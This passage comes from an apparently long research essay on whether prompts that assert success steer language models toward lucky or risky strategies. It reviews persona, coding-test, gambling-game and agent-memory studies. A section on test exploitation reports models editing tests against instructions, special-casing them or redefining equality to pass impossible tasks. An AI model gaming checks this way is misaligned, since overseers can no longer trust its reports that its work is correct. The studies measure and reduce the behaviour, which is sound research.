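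Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that personas lowered accuracy on another exam, MMLU. In their main comparison, it fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. They also tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters under three conditions: no persona, the average of twelve personas, and the expert persona that matched the subject. Four of the twelve personas, including a critic and a safety monitor, were not subject experts.

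| Model | No persona | Average of twelve personas | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

All five models did worse with a matching expert persona than with no persona. The matching expert beat the average persona in only two models, by about one point in one and two points in the other. Most of the drop in performance therefore seems to come from having a persona at all, and claiming expertise does little to offset it.

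The largest drops may not reflect lost knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A score that low suggests the model often answered in the wrong format or kept choosing the same letter. Hu and colleagues think a persona shifts the model toward following instructions and interferes with recalling facts.

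Hu and colleagues also report gains, mostly in tasks where how the answer is written matters. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another language model graded out of 10, expert personas improved scores in five of eight categories. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but fell by 0.65 for coding. The margins of error were often around half a point, so the individual changes are uncertain. Hu and colleagues say the science persona added no new facts but led the model to structure its answers in a way the grader preferred.

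The clearest benefit came from a persona that described the model as a safety monitor. It raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. But the two models whose names begin with R1 refused almost none with or without the persona. Their developers had trained existing models on the output of a reasoning model. Hu and colleagues say this data contained no safety examples and erased the earlier safety training, and they conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that survived training. This closely matches the chess result, where CHSM8 could not act on a request for weak play that no training example had shown.

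### Expertise as a style

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the word "expert" more directly by putting 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini. The questions covered 38 professions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question with no role, with a simple expert persona, and with more detailed role descriptions that two automatic methods had selected. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers on a five-point scale without being told which prompt had produced them.

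| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| Simple expert persona | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, better selection method | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The personas made the answers seem more expert and less clear, while accuracy hardly changed. The answers with detailed roles were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. This was partly deliberate, since Xiao and colleagues wrote the role descriptions to encourage professional terminology. Model graders also tend to favour long answers, which could have inflated the grades for depth.

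Detailed roles did help in some areas. In medicine, the average grade rose from 4.39 to 4.46 with the better selection method, and there was a similar but less certain gain in psychology. Personas did best on requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain, where a cautious, structured answer is useful in itself. They did worst on requests to explain a concept. The gains are small, and overall, personas seem to change the manner of answers more than how often they are right.

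Earlier studies cited by Hu and colleagues also disagree. Kong and colleagues found that role-play improved reasoning, but Zheng and colleagues found no reliable benefit across 162 roles. Differences between tasks and models may explain much of the disagreement. None of the three trials described here included the strongest models of 2026, so a newer model could respond differently.

Information about the person asking can matter more than flattery of the model. *Who's Asking?* (2025) added descriptions of the user to factual questions. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, descriptions that fitted the topic raised accuracy in almost all of the six models, and the gain was significant in three. Descriptions that did not fit reduced accuracy by up to 55% of its original value. The descriptions contain no claim that the answer will be good, so a prompt can change accuracy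 considerably without acting as a label for success. The fitting descriptions may help because they add context that goes with biomedical writing, or the mismatched ones may distract the model.

### Why exam questions cannot reveal lucky strategies

The persona trials weaken premise 3 for one popular kind of prompt, and a weak label cannot do much to select luck.

However, these trials would not have detected a preference for lucky strategies. An exam question has a fixed answer, so the only way to succeed by luck is to guess, and repeating the question reveals guessing. A model that guessed at random among four options each time would have only about a 0.3% chance of being right in most of 25 attempts. The questions also offer no choice between a steady method and a gamble that occasionally does much better. Experiments that give models investor personas and let them choose between bets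 come closer to testing for this preference.

Accuracy can stay the same while other behaviour changes, as the longer answers and extra refusals show. Someone who asks an "expert entrepreneur" for a business plan may get a different plan than they would from a plain assistant, and no answer key would show whether that plan is riskier.

Claims about results may also be much stronger labels than claims about authors. In another invented example, 1% of the business plans in a body of text belong to billionaires. The phrase "first billion" appears alongside 20% of those plans but only 0.1% of the others, mostly in advertisements and fiction. The phrase raises the chance that a plan is a billionaire's from 1% to 67%. It multiplies the odds by 200, whereas the claim of expertise multiplied them by 2. The speed tags show that a model can respond strongly to a label for results when training has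 paired the label with those results. The persona trials changed the model's assigned role but not the promised result, so they cannot show how models respond to a phrase such as "first billion".

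## What asking for code that passes tests selects

Tests usually give the same result every time, so a bad program is unlikely to pass them all through a lucky run. It can still pass if the tests happen to miss its flaws, and such false positives are the closest equivalent in programming to the founder who got rich by luck.

### How many passing programs are right

Let $p$ be the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are right. Suppose the tests pass a share $g$ of the right programs and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Among the programs that pass, the share that are right is

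$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,g}{p\,g + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose 5% of attempts are correct and correct programs always pass. Then 10,000 attempts include 500 correct programs and 9,500 wrong ones. If weak tests pass 4% of the wrong programs, 380 get through, and only 57% of the passing programs are correct. If stricter tests pass 0.1% of the wrong programs, about 10 get through, and 98% of the passing programs are correct.

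Keeping only the programs that pass multiplies the odds that a program is right by $g/f$, so even a weak test helps if right programs pass it more often than wrong ones. Selecting for results above an extreme success threshold can instead favor a gamble over a better strategy, because the gamble can exceed the threshold more often.

The difficulty of the problem matters as much as the quality of the tests. If only 0.5% of attempts are correct, just 11% of the programs that pass the same weak tests are correct.

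"False-positive rate" can mean either the share of wrong programs that pass (4% with the weak tests) or the share of passing programs that are wrong (43%). The measurements below are of the second kind unless stated otherwise.

Someone who keeps asking the model for programs until one passes the weak tests will get a correct one 57% of the time, however many attempts it takes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this ceiling on accuracy using two sets of short Python exercises, checking the programs that passed the original tests against much larger hidden sets. Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

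When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on a hard problem, passing the tests is weaker evidence that a program is correct.

### AlphaCode's correctness tag

The clearest example of a literal success label comes from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming competitions. Li, Choi and colleagues (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022) trained it first on public code and then on about 13,000 competition problems with the programs people had submitted. According to the averages they report, about 36% of these submissions were correct. Competition sites keep failed submissions, so Premise 2 hardly applies to this record.

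Li and colleagues added a few lines above each problem description, including the problem's difficulty rating and the programming language. One line read either "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION", depending on whether the submission that followed was correct. The model thus learned to write both correct and incorrect programs. When it generated programs for new problems, this line always read "CORRECT SOLUTION", which is success conditioning with the condition written into the prompt.

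AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded those that failed the one or two example tests in the problem statement. It then submitted ten of the rest, and the problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the hidden tests. The table shows the share of problems, with 95% confidence intervals, that a version with about a billion parameters solved before and after Li and colleagues introduced the tag.

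| Programs generated per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% (6.4–7.0) | 10.6% (9.8–11.1) |
| 10,000 | 13.7% (12.8–14.9) | 16.6% (16.4–16.9) |
| 100,000 | 19.3% (18.1–20.0) | 20.2% (19.6–20.7) |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% (21.3–23.0) | 23.2% (21.7–23.9) |

The gain was large with 1,000 programs but uncertain with 100,000 or more. A very large sample may contain correct programs even without the tag, and the example tests can then filter out many of the incorrect ones. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the tag, because the same step added a second training task, predicting whether each submission was correct.

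A separate experiment changed only the tag in a trained model's prompt. With "INCORRECT SOLUTION", the model solved fewer problems when it could submit ten programs, but not when it could submit every program it wrote. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have written more programs that passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones. That would fit the result, because one right program among thousands is enough when submissions are unlimited, but when only ten are allowed, these false positives take the place of right programs.

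The label's origin is also consistent with this. Competitors often test their programs on the examples and fix them before submitting, so many incorrect submissions are probably near misses of this kind.

Removing the tag lowered both scores, but not significantly. This comparison is the closest to an ordinary user adding a claim of success to a prompt, and it shows no clear benefit. However, it is hard to interpret because the model had learned from submissions marked one way or the other, so a prompt with neither tag was unfamiliar. AlphaCode therefore supports premise 3 for an accurate label attached to the training data, but much less for a phrase that a user adds.

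A label associated with skilled programmers, such as a high difficulty rating, does not always help. The people who solve the highest-rated problems are mostly the best competitors, yet prompts with a high rating generally worked worse than prompts with a low one.

### What the tests missed

A tag that marks programs as correct is only as reliable as the tests used to assign it. Li and colleagues measured the quality of the tests in several collections of programming problems, including the older APPS and HumanEval and their own CodeContests, which they built for AlphaCode. For each collection, they took 50 problems that their model had apparently solved and checked one accepted program per problem by hand.

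| Collection | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

Li and colleagues created the added tests by altering the inputs of existing ones, for example by changing a number slightly. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests, so the added tests may not account for the whole improvement.

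With 50 programs per collection, the final 4% is two wrong programs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The fall from 62% is still far too large to be chance. Nearly half of the accepted programs remained wrong or too slow, partly because the competition site does not display its longest tests in full. "Correct" in this collection therefore often means only that a program eventually gives the right answer.

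Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the CodeContests tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. On 35 of 122 problems, at least one of them failed. Some of the problems allow several correct answers but have tests that accept only one, so passing depends partly on guessing which one.

Brown and colleagues also found a case where passing the tests depended on luck. SWE-bench is a set of problems reported by users of open-source software. A model solves one by writing a patch, or change to the code, that passes the project's tests. In a smaller version called SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that could give different results for the same patch. For instance, some patches put items in a Python set, which has no fixed order, and passed only when the items happened to come out in the right order.

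Rerunning the tests exposes this kind of luck, since a patch that passes half the time has only a 3% chance of passing five times in a row. An ordinary false positive passes because of which tests happened to be chosen, and programmers can still improve those tests years later.

### False positives in newer benchmarks

Newer measurements vary widely, largely because researchers use different methods to look for errors. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an audit of 877 patches that had passed the selected tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by people. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. Another 215 passed those tests but behaved differently from the official fix on some input, which is not necessarily an error. The auditors examined 77 of the patches with such differences and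 judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an older analysis of 251 patches written with GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest of these SWE-bench estimates. The researchers had GPT-5 write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell to fifth.

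GPT-5 could see the official fix while writing the tests, so some tests required details that other valid fixes would lack. Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 problems and corrected them. When the new tests for those 53 problems were excluded, 1,683 patches (15%) still failed. The results come from systems submitted by the end of 2025, so current rates may differ. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, did not have better tests. The average score fell by 16.5 percentage points there, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

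Other benchmarks have much lower rates. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 fixes to competition programs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and found only 4 wrong (1.9%). It also cites a rate of 6.5% for programs written from scratch for a similar collection. Competition organisers design their tests to catch wrong programs. Debugging also starts from a nearly right program, which probably raises the share of right candidates, and the arithmetic predicts fewer false positives when that share is high.

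Adding tests usually involves a trade-off. On 120 of 257 problems in a sample from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), added tests reduced the share of wrong programs that passed. On 134, they reduced the share of supposedly correct programs that passed. Some of those programs were actually wrong, but others were correct and failed because the new tests were faulty. The added tests therefore lowered $f$ but sometimes also lowered $g$.

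### Passing by accident and exploiting the tests

Most of the false positives in SWE-bench look like ordinary mistakes. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches that their new tests rejected and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. In one problem, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test only used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Nothing in these patches suggests an attempt to get around the test.

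Repeated revision can make accidental passes more common. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 problems and then revised them using the results of tests generated by another program. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed these tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) were false positives that failed the hidden tests. After revision, 251 passed, including 64 false positives. Revision increased the number of passing patches by 22 and the number of false positives by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. Most of the apparent progress was false, and a model can produce it simply by fixing whatever fails the generated tests.

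A program exploits a test when it contains something whose only purpose is to satisfy that test. The most familiar form is special-casing, in which the program recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer, like the sorting program with three stored answers. Such a program passes because of a flawed success criterion rather than luck, and a more capable programmer can exploit tests more reliably.

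It is often hard to tell from the code alone which of the two has happened. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, uses separate labels for incomplete programs that fit the tests too closely and for programs that exploit the tests. When the evidence is ambiguous, its auditors must choose the first label. A value that appears in both the program and the tests does not count as exploitation if the task itself requires it.

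*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by giving models tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. In the paper's illustration, a program must recognise prime numbers, but one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A correct program must fail that test, so $g$ is zero and selecting for success leaves only wrong programs, however strict the tests are otherwise.

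Zhong and colleagues made SWE-bench tasks impossible by changing one expected result in each task's tests. With instructions designed to discourage cheating, GPT-5 still passed 76% of these tasks, but it passed only 2.9% of short competition problems altered in a similar way. Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to, while others special-cased them or redefined when two values count as equal. One model said its change kept the program compatible with older code, and the researchers could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

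### How the wording changes the rate

Zhong and colleagues also varied the prompt on competition problems that included pairs of contradictory tests. The loosest version asked the model to follow the specification and pass all tests, and a second version left out the request to pass tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either version. The strictest version told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to tailor the code to it. This reduced GPT-5's cheating rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. The wording did not significantly affect performance on the ordinary versions of the problems.

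So asking the model to pass the tests had little effect by itself, but telling it what to do about a bad test had a large effect. The goal may have been obvious without the request, because the model could always see the tests and received feedback when it failed them. The experiment shows that wording can affect exploitation, but it did not test outcome-conditioned prompts, because it used instructions ("pass all tests") rather than statements about the code to come ("the function below passes all tests").

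Wording mattered less on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. With contradictory tests, a looser request raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting GPT-5 end the task by flagging it for a person to look at had a much larger effect, lowering its rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

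Newer models still exploit tests, though apparently less often. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used the contradictory SWE-bench tasks with the strict instructions and reported exploitation rates of 28–30% for four Claude Sonnet and Opus models and 18% for Claude Fable 5. These rates are only roughly comparable with those from the 2025 study because the setup differed somewhat.

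Liang and colleagues then gave the models their own notes from ten earlier repair jobs in which the code was right and the test was out of date, so changing the test was the proper solution. With these notes, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's barely changed. The earlier repairs had not succeeded by luck. Opus 4.8 reused a sound method on tasks where it was wrong, and better tests in the original jobs would not have prevented that.

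## How models choose when outcomes depend on chance

Exam questions and software tests rarely include gambles that lose on average but sometimes bring a very large gain. Other experiments give models such gambles, or ask them to judge results that may be due to chance. None combines a success prompt with selectively reported text, but together they show when models take bad risks and what else might explain this behavior.

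### Games that lose money on average

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play games that a player should leave at once. The version presented at NeurIPS in 2026 covers two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and four commercial ones: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. All six are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models.

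In the investment game, a model starts with $100. Each round, it can stop and keep its money or stake some of it on one of three gambles. Llama and Gemma had these options:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payout per dollar staked | Average result per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 50% | $1.80 | −$0.10 |
| Medium variance | 25% | $3.60 | −$0.10 |
| High variance | 10% | $9.00 | −$0.10 |

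The other models also chose among three losing gambles, and the safest and riskiest again had the same average loss. A higher average return therefore can't explain a preference for the riskiest gamble.

Lee and colleagues compared four prompts, with 2,400 games each. One described only the game, one also told the model to maximise its final balance, one told it to set its own target, and one did both. Telling the model to maximise its balance left the bankruptcy rate at about 19%. Telling it to set a target raised the rate to about 36%, with or without the instruction to maximise, and raised the share of high-variance choices from 26–32% to 38–42%.

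The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Bankruptcy without a target | Bankruptcy with a target | High-variance choices without a target | High-variance choices with a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% | 49.5% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% | 33.2% | 35.8% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
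| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 10.8% | 20.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.6% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The high-variance figures for the two GPT models are unreliable because many of their replies reached the length limit before stating a decision, and the scoring program then counted the last option mentioned. In the replies that did state a decision, the share rose from about 5% to 20–26%, so the direction of the effect is reliable, but its size is uncertain.

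Neither instruction is an outcome-conditioned prompt, because neither states that the game will end well. Still, "maximise your balance" is close to what many users mean when they ask for a successful plan, and here it did not increase bankruptcy. That result may not hold for other games, since in the study's slot-machine game the same instruction was associated with larger bets and more bankruptcies.

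### Why a target can make a gamble sensible

A target balance works like a success threshold that the player sets, and it can make variance useful even in a game that loses money on average. Suppose a player with $100 stakes $10 on a single round of the investment game. A win brings the balance to $108 with the low-variance gamble, $126 with the medium one and $180 with the high one. All three leave the player with $99 on average. A player who wants at least $105 should choose the low-variance gamble, because it reaches that target half the time. Only the high-variance gamble can reach a target of $150.

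The same is true over many rounds. Suppose the player stakes $10 per round and stops only after reaching $180 or running out of money. The calculated chance of reaching $180 is 43% with the high-variance gamble and only about 12% with the low-variance one. The player goes broke in all the other games, so refusing to stop early can cause many bankruptcies with either gamble.

The results therefore need not come from imitating stories of lucky winners. A program with no exposure to such stories would also gamble more if it was designed to reach its target. Its mistake would be setting a target above $100.

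Targets do not explain everything the models did. By a strict count, models told to set a target raised it during play in 25–37% of games, sometimes after reaching the old one, when a player with a fixed target would have stopped.

Losses also led to more betting. In the slot-machine game, a bet has a 30% chance of tripling. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, and in 5% when it chose one bet size at the start and had to keep it. When it could choose a new bet each round, up to $70, it went bankrupt in 85% of games. It bet less per round in those games but always bet again after its first loss. This pattern has no obvious link to success prompts, because it is triggered by a recent loss rather than a promise of winning.

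### Advice and examples in the prompt

Lee and colleagues also tested an instruction about expected value, the average result over many plays. It told the model that the slot machine loses money on average and that stopping at once gives the best expected result. With free choice of bets up to $70, this had a large effect on the models that had gone bankrupt without it:

| Model | Bankruptcy without the instruction | Bankruptcy with the instruction |
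|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% |

The instruction contains the right answer, so the test shows whether models can follow good advice, not whether they would work out the answer themselves. Giving them the odds alone helped less. Among prompts with the same number of added statements, those that gave both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower.

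In another test, closer to imitation, the researchers put an example game in the prompt, in which a player either bet cautiously or kept raising the bet. They tried both examples on three models, with fixed and with free bets. Only one of the six combinations of model and bet type showed a clear difference between the examples. With free bets, Gemini went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. Llama's rate with free bets was about 82% after either example.

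Even the Gemini result is uncertain, because both examples contained an arithmetic error that overstated the player's balance after a win. The escalating player won a larger bet, so the error made escalating look more profitable than it was. The test provides little evidence that models copy a risky player. However, several combinations had almost no bankruptcies to begin with, and one example in a prompt may influence a model much less than thousands of success stories in its training text.

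### Lessons from lucky and unlucky runs

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) separates good decisions from good outcomes in a test of how AI agents built on newer models learn from their own experience. Some agents write a short lesson after each task and read it before the next one. If chance decided the outcome, the lesson may be bad advice.

Nakayashiki created 256 artificial tasks, such as sending invoices or exporting data. Each task had two tools that cost the same. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of its recorded runs and the worse one in 50–70%. The experiment then had three steps:

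1. A model read about a previous run, in which an agent had used one of the tools and had either succeeded or met a temporary error. The experimenter had assigned the outcome, so it contained no new information about the tool.
2. The model wrote a lesson from that run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents.
3. A fresh session of the same model saw the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

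For comparison, other sessions included an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The table shows how often, on average, the 11 models chose the worse tool.

| Previous run | With the lesson | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| The better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| The worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Nakayashiki's main measure also subtracts any difference the lessons made when the run had gone the other way. By this measure, the effect was about 11 percentage points (+0.112) after an unlucky failure and indistinguishable from zero (+0.002) after a lucky success.

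The models therefore overreacted to bad luck but did not copy choices that succeeded by luck. The argument about success prompts predicts the opposite error, that models will copy lucky choices. Both errors come from judging a decision by its outcome, but only copying lucky choices would lead a model to recommend a reckless founder's plan.

The lesson had this effect only when combined with the reported failure. When the same lesson followed a report that the better tool had succeeded, models chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

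### What the full record ruled out

The lucky success was unlikely to mislead the models, because every session included each tool's failure rate. In one task, the better tool had worked in 210 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more success raises the worse tool's rate from 60.4% to 60.6%. Survivorship bias arises when failures are hidden, so this experiment removed the condition the argument depends on.

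Without the record, a reader could reasonably trust the lucky tool, even though it is the worse one. Suppose the reader knows only that one of the two tools has just worked. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the reader should now expect that tool to work two thirds of the time and the other tool to work half the time.

A record that listed only successes would be less misleading than no record. Both tools ran equally often in the same task, so the list would show 210 successes for the better tool and 145 for the worse one. The worse tool would have more successes on the list only if people had used it at least 1.45 times as often or had been more likely to record its successes. Nakayashiki's results therefore suggest that models can resist one lucky success when they have the full record, but they don't show that models can correct for a selective record.

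### Reactions to an unlucky failure

Some of the switching after a failure may also have been reasonable. The effect was 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the record stated that failures were independent one-off events. It was 18 points in the other half, where the record did not say this and a recent failure might have meant that something was broken. In the task with 210 and 145 successes, switching would make sense if the better tool had more than a 31% chance of having stopped working altogether. Only the 4-point effect is clearly an error, though the lesson added no new facts in either case.

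The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after an unlucky failure. GPT-6 Luna did so in 3% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 5%. The next table shows the six models with larger effects and two attempts to reduce those effects.

| Model | Original instructions | Added note on judging decisions | One instruction for all outcomes |
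|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| **Average of all 11 models** | **11.6%** | **7.5%** | **3.1%** |

The added note asked the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. The other remedy replaced ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures with a single instruction, which also allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. Both helped on average, but neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. Every failure in the study was uninformative, so the results don't show whether these remedies would stop an agent from learning that a tool really had broken.

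The original instructions may explain why failures had a larger effect than successes. After a failure, the model is asked to work out why the run failed and to prefer concrete recovery procedures. This suggests that the agent did something wrong, even if it was only unlucky. In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson to switch tools immediately after an error. That is sensible advice within a run, but the agent in the next session applied it to its first choice in a new run. In one of its lessons, Claude Opus 5.5 instead called a single failure "expected variance".

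A lesson can also influence a model more than a direct order does. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed an unexplained note to use the worse tool, but both switched more often after reading their own lessons. Testing whether a model resists obviously bad advice may therefore not show how it responds to advice with a plausible reason.

Memories can also mislead agents when they are wrongly labeled as successes. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that grade their own past work and reuse the examples with high grades. The agents often gave wrong answers high grades and then treated them as reliable examples. On a benchmark of database queries, an agent without a memory got 52.4% right and one with self-graded memories got 54.0%. Lowering the grades of suspicious memories raised the second figure to 56.9%. The false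 labels come from flawed tests rather than luck, since a wrong query would still be wrong if it were run again.

### Judging success without seeing the failures

Unlike Nakayashiki's test, the older survivorship test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* sometimes hid the failures from the models. It described a manager trying to pick good options from a mixed group. One version of the prompt gave only the percentage of good options that had a certain feature, while the other also gave the percentage for the bad options. Both percentages were always between 90% and 95%, so the feature was almost useless for telling good options from bad. The models rated the feature's importance from 1 to 7.

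The score measures how much more important the feature seemed when the prompt left out the bad options. A rating of 5 without them and 3 with them, for example, gives a score of 0.4. The average over 20 models was 0.41, compared with about zero for random answers. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.82 and GPT-4o scored 0.79, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-3.5 scored about zero.

These scores are hard to interpret. A model that ignores the numbers scores zero, so the weaker models may have done well by ignoring them. Rating a feature higher when the figure for failures is missing is also partly justified. If 92% of good options have a feature and nothing is known about the bad ones, the feature could well be useful. The test shows that most of these models responded to the figure for failures when they had it and did not fully allow for its absence when they didn't. It does not show how much they should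 have allowed for it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) described people who had succeeded or failed at something, such as a maths competition, and asked models to choose the cause from effort, ability, task difficulty and luck. They mainly wanted to know whether the answers depended on the person's gender, race, religion or nationality, but the results also bear on whether models treat success as a sign of skill.

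Two of the three main models, Qwen-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, chose effort most often as the explanation and task difficulty least often. The smallest, Aya Expanse 8B, put more weight on difficulty and luck. When the prompt mentioned a second person with the same outcome, Llama and Aya gave more weight to effort and ability as causes of success, while Qwen gave more weight to outside causes.

A model that attributes most success to effort might trust a winner's strategy too much. However, the study cannot show that any model underestimates luck, because nobody knows how much luck contributed to each invented success. Effort and ability are reasonable explanations for winning a maths competition but clearly wrong ones for winning a lottery. Testing models on games with a known amount of chance would therefore give better evidence of whether they underestimate luck.

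### Investor personas

Expert personas had little effect on the accuracy of exam answers, but they might change a model's attitude to risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B answer a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab uses to assess investors. Each model answered it 100 times for every persona. The table shows the average risk tolerance, with higher scores meaning more willingness to take risks.

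| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor, no further detail | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Professional investing experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |
| Below average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

Professional experience raised the scores by only 2 to 6 points, while a lack of experience lowered them by 11 to 15. This resembles the exam results, in which low-knowledge personas often lowered scores more than expert personas raised them. Part of the effect of experience is automatic, because the questionnaire awards points for investment knowledge and for having owned riskier investments.

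Wealth describes a result more directly than experience does, and it raised the scores more, by 5 to 11 points. A prompt about a rich founder might similarly lead a model towards riskier advice. But rich people can afford larger losses, so a model could link wealth to risk without copying anyone's lucky strategy. Tolerating risk is also not a mistake in itself, since riskier investments such as shares often have higher average returns than cash.

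Cho and colleagues measured the attitudes that models stated while playing the role of an investor. They did not ask the models to choose between investments with known odds or to advise anyone else. A model in this role might state that it accepts high risk and still turn down a gamble that loses money on average.

### The missing experiment

To test the argument directly, researchers would need training text from which known stories are missing, a prompt that asserts success, and choices whose true value is known. They could create the text by simulating thousands of businesses and writing a short history of each one.

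For example, half of the businesses could follow the steady plan from the earlier example of selective reporting, with an average payoff of 0.9, and half could take the gamble, with an average payoff of 0.6. The researchers would train otherwise identical base models on three versions of the histories: a complete record, one that omits nine in ten failures, and one that omits nine in ten steady successes. They should give the two strategies invented names and swap the names in some runs, so that a model could not rely on anything it had learned elsewhere.

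Each model would then continue the story of a new business under different prompts. The table shows how often a model would gamble if it exactly imitated the histories that match each prompt, with its average payoff in brackets.

| Prompt | Complete record | Most failures missing | Most steady successes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim about the outcome | 50% (0.75) | 29% (0.81) | 84% (0.65) |
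| "This business succeeded" | 25% (0.83) | 25% (0.83) | 77% (0.67) |
| "This business earned the top payoff" | 100% (0.60) | 100% (0.60) | 100% (0.60) |

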